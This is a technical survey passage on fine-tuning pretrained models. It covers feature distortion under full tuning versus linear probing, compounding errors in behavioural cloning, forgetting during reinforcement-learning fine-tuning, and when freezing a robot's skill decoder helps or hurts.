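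Early stopping did not close the gap between full tuning and probing. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for full tuning, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing, whose one setting they chose the same way.

A shortage of data was not the cause either, because the training sets ranged from about 20,000 examples to more than a million. DomainNet, one of the smallest, was the only dataset on which full tuning also did worse in-distribution, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that its small size may be the reason. But the satellite dataset was about as small, and full tuning had the best in-distribution score on it.

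They discuss very small datasets only in a short remark. With too few examples, even ordinary new cases of the same task can lie outside the directions that the training data cover, and the distortion may then raise in-distribution error too. They cite image experiments by Simon Kornblith and colleagues in which probing could do better than full tuning with very few examples, but full tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class. Three robot demonstrations are probably too few by that standard, though the comparison is loose because a demonstration contains hundreds of similar states and a robot task has no classes.

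Measurements of the features partly support the theory. On Living-17, full tuning moved the features of in-distribution pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution pictures by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Starting from a good head therefore reduced the movement by a factor of nearly 20, as the theory implies. But under full tuning, the features of out-of-distribution pictures moved almost 90% as far as those of in-distribution ones, whereas in the linear model the features of a perpendicular input do not move at all. Real photographs of different bears have a lot in common, so training on some affects the features of others.

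### How much depends on the untrained head?

For deep networks, the theory needs an account of how training on one input changes the features of another. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, provide one using the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. In this approximation, one pass of full tuning changes the features φ of an input x by

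$$\phi_{\text{after}}(x)-\phi_{\text{before}}(x)=\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

The error δᵢ is the difference between the correct label for training example i and the network's initial probabilities. V₀ is the starting head, η is the learning rate, and the kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on xᵢ affects the features of x. In the linear model, the kernel is zero for perpendicular inputs, which reproduces Kumar and colleagues' result. In a deep network it is rarely zero, so training also changes the features of unfamiliar inputs.

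The formula also shows why probing first helps: a fitted head makes smaller errors, and smaller errors move the features less. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that the loss and accuracy at the start of fine-tuning determine the "energy" available to change the features, and that more energy moves them further from where they began.

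Tomihari and Sato found that probing also helps by making the head's weights much larger. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, the size of the head grew from 0.78 to 31. A large head turns a small change in the features into a large change in the output, so the network can correct its remaining errors without changing the features much. When they rescaled the head before tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. The drawback was overconfidence. In the worst case on RTE, the LP-FT model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 64 percentage points, compared with 53 for full tuning, though a simple rescaling of the outputs reduced these gaps to 14 and 26, respectively. The head grows because more confident answers keep lowering the usual classification loss, so a policy that predicts continuous actions may not get this benefit.

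The analysis covers only a single pass through the data and small weight changes, but a test from another field also supports the link between feature movement and lost accuracy. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studies many users who each adapt a shared model to their own data. Full tuning moved the features further than LP-FT did and lost more accuracy on the other users' data. LP-FT kept more of that accuracy even when both methods fitted the user's own data equally well, so its advantage did not come merely from training less.

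Engineers often build large robot models by taking a pretrained vision-language model and attaching a new, untrained network that produces actions. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that training the two together made the robot worse at following instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. The researchers reduced this problem by blocking the new network's gradient from reaching the pretrained model, which they trained separately on actions written as text-like tokens. Freezing the pretrained model resulted in 0% performance because it had never learned features suited to robot control.

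*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports a similar effect from an extra head added to a robot policy. The policy averaged 96.2% on simulated tasks when the head's gradient was blocked from reaching the pretrained part, and 85.5% when it was not blocked, which was 7.6 points lower than with no extra head. In both studies, the new part had its own training objective as well as untrained weights, and either could have caused the damage. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights. Action heads that started with weights from the pretrained model led to higher success rates than heads that started with random weights, but the measurements concern the structure of the heads, not damage to the features beneath them.

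However, starting with a pretrained head does not prevent the loss. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) studied CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP can classify pictures without further training because its text encoder turns the class names into a ready-made head. Full tuning from this head on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 68.2% to 82.8%. But accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings, and from 52.1% to 39.2% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. It dropped on six of the eight distribution shifts they tested.

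The starting head may still matter, because a head that gets almost a third of ImageNet wrong leaves plenty of error to move the features. But Nam and colleagues also measured the movement, and on DomainNet the features of out-of-distribution pictures moved further than those of the training domain, which is the opposite of what the theory implies. They suggest that its assumptions fail in practice, because real networks are not linear and out-of-distribution pictures are not perpendicular to the training data. When accuracy fell in their experiments, the learned match between images and text also weakened.

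### When probing first is not enough

LP-FT works best if the pretrained features already contain nearly everything the new task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied what happens when a feature is missing. Their network's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. Pretraining has supplied m correct features, and the new task requires those and one more.

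When one feature is missing, probing finds the wrong head because it adjusts the weights on the other features to compensate. Once full tuning begins to learn the new feature, those weights have to change back, and the old features change with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". In their simulation, with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first, then got worse and ended with about as much distortion as full tuning. Probing alone distorted nothing but could not learn the new feature, so its error stopped falling early.

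Two other methods did much better. One penalises changes that move the feature weights away from their pretrained values. The other uses a much higher learning rate for the head than for the features, so that the head adapts almost at once to each small change in the features. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit where the head learns infinitely faster, the network can learn the new feature while keeping the old ones. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of old features. The proof assumes that the features are mutually perpendicular and that the input has many more dimensions than there are features.

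The worked example shows the same effect on a small scale, with the prediction for (0, 1) improving from 0.69 to 1.00 when the head learns ten times faster than the features. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that training the head at ten times the features' learning rate raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalising changes to the features raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT still did best, with 82.6%. The two studies are compatible if the pretrained features were nearly good enough to recognise the animals in Living-17, because probing would then have found a head that needed little correction.

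The initial size of the weights in each layer can also affect the outcome. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), Anguita derives exact errors for a simplified linear network and finds that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse old features and keep refining them. So two models with equally useful features could respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

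Results on brain recordings suggest that the effect of full tuning depends heavily on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full tuning with a probe on frozen features in 109 conditions, and full tuning did worse in 28 of them. With full tuning, EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, and its average loss across all 24 was 5.1 points. CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25, by an average of 5.9 points. The researchers attribute EEGPT's losses to feature distortion on small datasets, but they did not try LP-FT, which would have tested that explanation directly.

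Simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to rely on the simplest feature that fits the training data, may also be a problem. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) considers it alongside feature distortion. Preserving good features doesn't help if the head doesn't use most of them, so the researchers add methods to LP-FT that are meant to make the network use more complex features.

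### From classifiers to skill decoders

Theorem 3.3 applies to a model with good features and a poor output head. In the robot comparison by Kim and colleagues, the top-level policy and the skill decoder were both pretrained, and the frozen decoder was at the output end. The theorem therefore does not show that freezing the decoder should work better than tuning the whole model.

The theorem's assumptions also fit the robots badly in other ways. It requires fewer features than inputs, but in the kitchen SPiRL's skill prior turns 30 input numbers into 128 units per layer. And 750 recorded states could cover almost every direction in a 30-dimensional space, leaving few or no states perpendicular to them. Kumar and colleagues note that one could treat the network's weights, which far outnumber the training examples, as the input dimensions, but they leave that extension to future work.

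The coupling between the layers does carry over. Suppose a linear top-level policy with weights (0.8, 0.6) turns a two-number state into a code, and a decoder multiplies the code by 1 to produce an action. A demonstration shows that the action in state (1, 0) should now be 1.6. Suppose also that the old action in state (0, 1), which was 0.6, is still correct.

Tuning only the policy changes its weights to (1.6, 0.6), and the action in state (0, 1) stays at 0.6. Tuning both parts fits the demonstration equally well but changes the decoder's multiplier to 1.34. In state (0, 1), which no demonstration covered, the policy still sends the same code, but the decoder now turns it into an action of 0.80. The action changes because the policy's code for this state suited the old multiplier, and training did not adjust it for the new one.

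The same thing could happen in the kitchen. Early in tuning, the top-level policy might choose the code for lifting the kettle when the demonstrator turned on the burner. The error comes from that choice, but if the decoder is trainable, the gradient also changes the decoder, so that the kettle code produces something more like turning a burner. Like the untrained head, the top-level policy's wrong choices create large errors at the start, and the whole network changes to reduce them.

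This explanation fits the energy results at the source level, where the arm needed no new movements and full tuning did worse. It also implies that tuning should distort the decoder less if the top-level policy learns first. Kim and colleagues did not try the equivalent of LP-FT, which would be to tune the top-level policy with the decoder frozen and then train both. They could also have measured the distortion directly by comparing the decoder's actions for the same states and codes before and after tuning.

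The closest experiment with a frozen output part is in *Composed Fine-Tuning* (2020). Xie, Ma and Liang trained a network to repair corrupted code, then used it as the starting point for a model that translates informal descriptions of programs into working code. Ordinary full tuning damaged some of what the network had learned about valid code. Passing the tuned model's output through the original repair network raised the share of correct programs from 79.8% to 81.2%.

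They then froze the repair network and trained a second copy in front of it, much as a top-level policy sits in front of a frozen skill decoder. On one dataset, this produced 5% more correct programs than ordinary tuning, and 24% more with an unfamiliar kind of description, both as relative gains. On a dataset of competition problems, the gains were only 3% and 4%.

Xie and colleagues explain the benefit differently. If a frozen network can repair small mistakes, the part that feeds into it has a simpler job. For example, a network must learn every step to reproduce a staircase, but a straight line is enough if a later stage rounds the output to the nearest whole number. Their proof compares the simplest functions that would do each job. It leaves out where training starts and how the weights move, and feature distortion depends entirely on that movement.

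A skill decoder simplifies the top-level policy's job in the same way. Full tuning starts with the same good decoder, so it has this advantage at first too. Freezing only ensures that the decoder stays good while the policy learns to use it.

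## Why do small errors turn into failed tasks when a model acts?

A robot's actions help determine its next input, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next one. A robot's mistake can therefore cause covariate shift by taking the robot outside the demonstrated states, where another mistake is more likely. Full tuning could lower a robot's score by causing more first mistakes or by making the robot worse at recovering from them.

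### A cost that grows with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behavioural cloning can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restates the result. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and a policy π disagrees with the demonstrator π⋆ at a rate ε in the states that the demonstrator visits. Its total cost J over T steps then satisfies

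$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In a task of T steps, the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes does grow this way. A model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous output as input, so an error makes the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.5% and 280 steps, the model would make 1.4 mistakes on average if it always received the correct previous item. It makes about 93 when it uses its own outputs. The bound gives 392, which is more than the number of steps, so it isn't a useful limit at this length.

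The damage from a mistake depends on how easy it is to recover. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one mistake would add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. When recovery takes only a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T.

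They propose DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the error rate in those states. The policy acts, the demonstrator gives the right action for every state it reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. Few-shot imitation usually has only recorded demonstrations, with no demonstrator available to label new states.

### When a longer task does no harm

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how well a policy can do after training on n demonstrations with the usual log-probability loss. They assume that the same network acts at every step, that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly. If J now stands for reward, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at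 least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies training could choose from. The horizon T does not appear in the formula, but if the robot can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with T, which is still slower than quadratic growth.

The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the policy and the demonstrator first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. After they disagree, the policy can lose at most R in reward. Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the policy's shortfall, as a share of the reward, did not increase on longer tasks.

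The quadratic growth can return if each time step has a separate policy, or if the expert acts differently on different visits to the same state. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that dependence on the horizon can also be unavoidable when some of the expert's actions are corrupted.

The theorem also guarantees nothing with three demonstrations. Even if training only had to choose between two policies, the bound at 90% confidence would be 9.8R, almost ten times the whole reward, and it would take at least 30 demonstrations to guarantee anything. So cloning does not have to fail on long tasks, but these results do not show that few-shot cloning is safe.

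### Why robots are harder to imitate than text

A network that chooses among a few buttons can match the demonstrator exactly, but one that outputs joint speeds will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effects of a disturbance die away quickly.

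The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations do not show which system the learner is in, and copying either demonstrator in the wrong system makes small errors grow. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would not reproduce the demonstrated actions. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well must therefore fail badly in one of the two.

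This is a worst case, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' work did not show such growth even though its actions were continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid it, such as using demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states, or using policies that commit to several actions at once. But if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations avoids exponential growth in every case.

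SPiRL's original decoder expands one code into a fixed sequence of actions. Committing to several actions in this way is known as action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms roughly meet this condition because a low-level controller steers them to each commanded position. For less stable systems, the paper recommends adding noise while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include corrections.

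In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) find that much of the benefit of action chunking comes from using older observations, which have had less time to accumulate error. On 90 simulated household tasks, policies that chose each action from the current image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts. Chunking raised this to 89.2%, and choosing each action from an image several steps old raised it to 94.0%. On a difficult tool-hanging task, however, delay alone reached 51.6%, compared with 75.2% for chunking. SPiRL-c's closed-loop decoder gives up some of the protection that chunking and delay provide.

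The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated furniture-assembly task and varied how many actions the robot carried out before looking again. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, four actions at a time worked best, which they attribute to compounding errors. From 200 demonstrations upwards, compounding errors had only a modest effect, and habits that the policy could not infer from two frames, such as pausing for a set time, mattered more. Compounding errors may well matter more with only three demonstrations, but that is an extrapolation from much larger datasets.

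### After the first slip

Suppose a policy has a 0.5% chance of leaving the demonstrated states at each step, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of staying within them for 280 steps is 0.995²⁸⁰, or about 25%, so it leaves them in about 75% of attempts. With a 0.25% chance per step, it still leaves them in about 50% of attempts.

A robot that leaves the demonstrated states can still complete the task. If it never returns, it spends an average of about 130 of the 280 steps in unfamiliar states, but with a 20% chance of returning at each step, it spends only about 7 there. Two policies that make first mistakes at the same rate can therefore get very different scores.

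Freezing the decoder could help the arm recover from errors. When the arm drifts from the three demonstrations, the 400 kitchen recordings may well include states like the one it has reached. In those states, a frozen decoder still turns each code into the same movement as before tuning, but a retuned decoder may not, for example because of feature distortion.

A frozen decoder still depends on the top-level policy for a sensible code, and it offers little protection in states that pretraining never covered. Reinforcement learning provides the most detailed evidence that tuning can spoil a model's behaviour in states the model does not visit during tuning.

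### Losing skills before they are needed

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a new task into "close" and "far". The model meets the close states from the start of fine-tuning, but reaches the far ones only after it has learned to get through the close ones. Pretraining may have taught it to handle the far states well, but training on the close states changes the same weights, so the model may have lost that skill by the time it reaches the far states.

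They describe two situations in which this happens. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained model performs well in the far states but not in the close ones. For example, a robot can already pick up an object, but must first learn to open the drawer that contains it. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained model is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and performs fairly well everywhere. Its small errors compound, so it rarely reaches the far states, and correcting its behaviour in the close states makes its behaviour worse in the far ones.

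A toy example with one weight, θ, and two states reproduces the coverage gap. In state 0, the model moves to state 1 with probability θ. In state 1, it stays there with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. Moving to state 1 or staying there earns 1 point, staying in state 0 earns nothing, and leaving state 1 loses 1 point. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before.

Pretraining uses only state 1 and gives θ = 0, so the model always stays in that state, which is correct. The new task starts in state 0, where a model with θ = 0 never moves. Increasing θ gets the model out of state 0 but also makes it more likely to leave state 1. Gradient steps stop at θ = 0.11, where the total is 2.22 points and the model stays in state 1 only 78% of the time. The best setting, θ = 1, gives 10 points, but the model would have to get worse before reaching it.

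In a version with different rewards and a different rule for staying in state 1, the model starts very close to the best policy. That small error still leads training to θ = 0.08, where the model spends much more time in state 0. Its score falls only slightly, from 10 to 9.93, but it has mostly stopped moving to state 1.

Wołczyk and colleagues also built a simple game in which a model walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. The model has two weights, one for a signal showing which way to go and one for a constant preference for left or right. Pretraining covers only the walk home. If the signal is weak, the model learns to rely on a constant preference for left, which also applies on the way out. Learning to walk right then destroys its ability to walk left. The model loses more of this ability when the apple is further away, because it takes longer to reach the part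 it was pretrained on.

### NetHack

NetHack is a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and searches for food. The pretrained model learned by cloning 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It scored 5,218 points, the best result for a neural network at the time. But it rarely left the first dungeon level, so the later levels were its far states, which makes this an example of an imperfect cloning gap.

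Wołczyk and colleagues tuned the model by reinforcement learning, with and without methods meant to preserve its old behaviour:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights. The penalty is the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⋆)² over all weights, where θᵢ⋆ is the pretrained value and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's behaviour depends on that weight.
- Rehearsal keeps a store of earlier states and penalises the model for choosing differently in them from the pretrained policy, or in NetHack from AutoAscend. The researchers call this method behavioural cloning.
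- Kickstarting penalises differences from the pretrained policy in the states that the tuned model currently visits.

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the pretrained model's score by nearly 90%, leaving it slightly worse than a model trained from scratch. EWC reduced the loss, but the result was still worse than no tuning. Only rehearsal and kickstarting improved on the pretrained model, and kickstarting doubled its score.

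To test the models directly on the far states, the researchers let AutoAscend play to the fourth level, saved 200 games there and had each model continue from them. The plainly tuned model got worse at this level, while the models with rehearsal or kickstarting improved. In Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boxes onto targets, rehearsal worked better than kickstarting. The stored games used for rehearsal included Sokoban levels, but the model's own early games did not, so kickstarting could not protect that skill.

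The table does not fully isolate the effect of these penalties. The researchers report that they froze the encoders, the parts that read the game's screen and messages, to make training more stable. They also switched off the usual bonus for varied actions in the runs with retention methods. Either choice may account for some of the difference. Because the encoders were frozen, the run with the best result combined partial tuning with staying close to the old policy.

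### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained a model on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then tuned it on the whole game from Room 1, which creates a coverage gap. They periodically placed the model directly in Room 7 to test how well it could still play from there.

Under plain fine-tuning, the model's success rate there fell considerably while it was still learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the model reached Room 7 on its own, but never returned to its original level. Rehearsal and EWC both kept it stable. Rehearsal gave the highest score in the whole game. The model trained with EWC learned quickly at first but ended below plain fine-tuning, so a model can evidently keep its old skills and still adapt less well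 to the new task.

In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. Pretraining had taught it the last two tasks perfectly. With plain fine-tuning, it forgot both while learning to hammer and push, and did no better overall than an arm trained from scratch. With rehearsal, it completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. Another method, which kept old experience in the training data, also beat plain fine-tuning.

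After 100,000 steps of tuning, the model controlling the arm still gave high probabilities to some of the right actions for pushing around the wall, but its success rate on that task had already dropped to zero. A policy that acts correctly in many states can still fail if a few bad actions take it to a state it can no longer handle.

Wołczyk and colleagues then changed the order so that the two familiar tasks came first. The forgetting disappeared, and plain fine-tuning did about as well as the retention methods. The arm used its old skills from the start of training, so gradient updates kept correcting them. This is strong evidence that the earlier forgetting was caused by a lack of practice.

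Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot. It made the tuned model copy the pretrained model in the early states, which the pretrained model had never learned to handle. Freezing a skill decoder has a similar weakness, because it preserves the decoder's behaviour even where it doesn't suit the new task.

### Forgetting or overfitting?

Both forgetting and overfitting can make a robot fail when it strays from its demonstrations. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes forgetting as losing previously acquired knowledge during a learning update, but an overfitted model may never have had the ability it lacks. For example, a network that starts from random weights can overfit by memorising three demonstrations, even though it has no earlier skills to forget.

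In the kitchen, a researcher could place the arm in states from the old recordings that are far from the three demonstrations. The original encoder would supply the code for the movement recorded there, and the researcher would run both the original decoder and the tuned one on it. Because both decoders receive the same code, a badly tuned top-level policy cannot affect the result. If only the tuned decoder fails, it has forgotten the movement, but if both fail, tuning did not cause the problem.

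Overfitting needs a separate test, using demonstrations of the new task that the model wasn't trained on. A model can both overfit and forget, because an update that makes it memorise a demonstration may also make it forget a movement it learned earlier.

Another check is rehearsal, which adds old states to the training data with the original decoder's actions as the correct answers. These examples contain no information about the new order of tasks, so if they restore the lost success, forgetting was probably part of the cause. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the extra examples also make it harder to memorise the demonstrations.

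### Learning from rewards and learning from recordings

The results of Wołczyk and colleagues do not apply directly to cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on the states it currently reaches, so its data lacks the later parts of a task until it can get that far. Demonstrations cover the whole task, so a cloned policy trains on the light switch as often as on the microwave and practices late skills from the start of training.

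Cloning risks failure in states just off the demonstrated path. A reinforcement learner eventually reaches many of these states through its own mistakes, and it learns from the rewards which actions work there. The model in Montezuma's Revenge partly relearned Room 7 this way. A model cloned from a fixed set of three demonstrations never gets this correction, however long it trains.

Training on the model's own behaviour can also protect old skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved the earlier abilities of language and robot models better than supervised fine-tuning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this advantage in language models mainly to training on the model's own outputs. In NetHack, though, the model's own games rarely went beyond the first level, so training on them could not protect its skills on other levels.

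With cloning, the obvious remedy is to keep some of the old recordings in the training data, as SAILOR does. A small number may be enough. In Wołczyk and colleagues' robot experiment, 100 stored samples preserved good performance, although the familiar skills dropped further at first than with a larger store. Kim and colleagues had all their pretraining data, so they could have mixed some of it in while tuning the decoder and compared the result with a frozen decoder.

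## When is tuning only the top level the worse choice?

Freezing the decoder helps only if the decoder can already produce the movements that the new task needs. A top-level policy acts by sending codes to the decoder, so it can only make the robot do things that some code produces. If the kitchen recordings never showed anyone turning a burner knob, there may be no code for it, and then top-level tuning cannot teach the arm to turn one. Kim and colleagues attribute SPiRL-c's low scores to this limit, writing that its decoder "can only generate skills present in its training data".

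### Missing movements and missing data

The error of a robot with a frozen decoder therefore has two parts. Let L(π) be the expected error when the policy π chooses the codes, and let π̂ be the policy that training finds from the demonstrations. Then

$$L(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi} L(\pi)}_{\text{coverage error}} \;+\; \underbrace{L(\hat\pi) - \min_{\pi} L(\pi)}_{\text{learning error}}$$

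The coverage error remains even if the policy always chooses the best available code. The learning error comes from having too few demonstrations to find those codes. More demonstrations reduce the learning error but not the coverage error. Making the decoder trainable lowers the coverage error, but it means fitting many more weights to the same few demonstrations.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup over an obstacle, and ten heights along the way describe its path. The decoder can produce only one shape of path, which the top-level policy can only raise or lower as a whole. Each demonstration gives the ten correct heights plus independent random errors, each with variance 1 cm².

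Full tuning sets each height to its average over n demonstrations, which gives an expected total squared error of 10/n. Top-level tuning estimates a single number, so random errors contribute only 1/n. But it keeps the old shape, which adds d², the squared mismatch that remains after the best possible shift. Its expected total squared error is therefore d² + 1/n.

| Demonstrations | Full tuning | Top level only, familiar shape (d² = 0) | Top level only, slightly new shape (d² = 2) | Top level only, very new shape (d² = 20) |
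|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 20.05 |

Full tuning does better than tuning only the top level once the number of demonstrations, n, exceeds 9/d², where d measures how new the shape is. It never does better on a familiar shape, but it needs five demonstrations to do better on a slightly new shape and one on a very new shape.

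Moving the shape only part of the way from the old one towards the demonstrated average can beat both top-level and full tuning. With three demonstrations and d² = 2, moving it 40% of the way gives an error of about 1.5, compared with 2.3 for top-level tuning and 3.3 for full tuning. The best fraction is larger for newer movements, reaching 87% at d² = 20.

The example leaves out compounding errors and damage to other movements. Both could raise the number of demonstrations that a real robot needs before full tuning works better than tuning only the top level.

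### Kitchen tasks with a missing object

Hakhamaneshi and colleagues tested new movements by removing from the kitchen data every recording whose file name mentioned a particular object, which left between 198 and 285 recordings for pretraining. The object stayed in the scene. They then provided ten demonstrations of a four-part task that included it. The score is again the number of parts completed in order.

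| Sequence | Missing from pretraining | FIST, no tuning | FIST, all networks tuned | FIST, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave, kettle, top burner, light switch | Top burner | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 3.6 ± 0.16 | 0.5 ± 0.16 |
| Microwave, bottom burner, light switch, slide cabinet | Microwave | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.3 ± 0.5 | 0.7 ± 0.15 |
| Microwave, kettle, slide cabinet, hinge cabinet | Kettle | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
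| Microwave, kettle, slide cabinet, hinge cabinet | Slide cabinet | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 0.0 | 0.8 ± 0.13 |

Without tuning, the arm completed two parts when the missing object came third, one when it came second, and none when it came first. The reported spread is zero in all four rows, so the arm apparently followed the demonstrations through the familiar movements and stopped at the first unfamiliar one.

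Tuning every network got the arm past that point. The ten demonstrations alone were not enough to teach the whole task, since the version without pretraining completed less than one part on average. Pretraining evidently taught enough general arm control for the demonstrations to add the missing movement.

The weakest result after tuning was 2.3, for the task that begins with the microwave. Hakhamaneshi and colleagues suggest that most recordings start with the microwave, so removing them left less data and less variety. The number of recordings cannot be the main reason, because 236 remained here and only 198 in the slide-cabinet case, where the tuned arm scored a perfect 4.0. A loss of variety could still explain the low score.

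FIST scored almost perfectly without tuning when the pretraining data included every object, so it needed tuning only for new movements.

Hakhamaneshi and colleagues report no scores for tuning just the skill-choosing network. Their early attempts at it failed, and they suspect that the frozen skills did not include the new parts of the task. That explanation fits the table, where untuned FIST already chose suitable skills up to the missing object, so choosing better skills would have helped little.

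A trainable decoder doesn't guarantee success either. In a simulated maze, Hakhamaneshi and colleagues blocked one region during pretraining and then gave ten demonstrations of reaching a goal inside it. Fully tuned FIST reached the goal in 91% to 100% of attempts, depending on the region, while fully tuned SPiRL reached it in only 0% to 2% and got stuck in corners. Moving through a corridor is much the same anywhere in a maze, so the task probably involved new positions more than new movements. SPiRL could change its decoder as freely as FIST could, but it had no demonstrated future state to guide its choice of skill.

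### Tuning only the last layer

Patacchiola, Sun and colleagues, in *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, tested a different kind of partial tuning. Their dataset, iMuJoCo, contains 154 variants of three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a two-legged walker. Each variant changes the mass, length, joint range or friction of one body part. For every variant, they trained a separate target policy by reinforcement learning and recorded 100 runs of 1,000 steps each.

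The researchers tuned a small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, that had learned to control the unmodified body. They trained it on 1, 10, 25 or 50 recordings of the target policy and measured how far its actions differed from the target's on the other recordings.

By this measure, tuning only the last layer was worse than full tuning with any number of recordings, and also worse than training a new network from scratch. For a walker with one foot 25% lighter, error followed the usual pattern, but reward behaved differently. The target policy earned a reward of 5,864.

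| Recordings | Error, full tuning | Error, last layer only | Reward, full tuning | Reward, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 4,660 | 4,662 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.272 | 3,342 | 4,016 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 4,441 | 2,216 |
| 25 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 5,498 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.023 | 5,797 | 2,227 |

With one recording, the last-layer version imitated the target much less accurately than full tuning but earned more reward. It earned more reward in 58 of the 64 walker variants. With ten recordings, full tuning earned more in all 64.

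The early lead is probably weak evidence of the quality of last-layer tuning. The untuned walker scored about 4,660, and tuning on one recording changed the last-layer version less than the fully tuned one, so the last-layer version may have kept more of its old gait. Both versions did worse than the untuned walker. Full tuning matched the target's actions fairly well in the recorded states, but small errors can still compound into a fall once the walker moves on its own.

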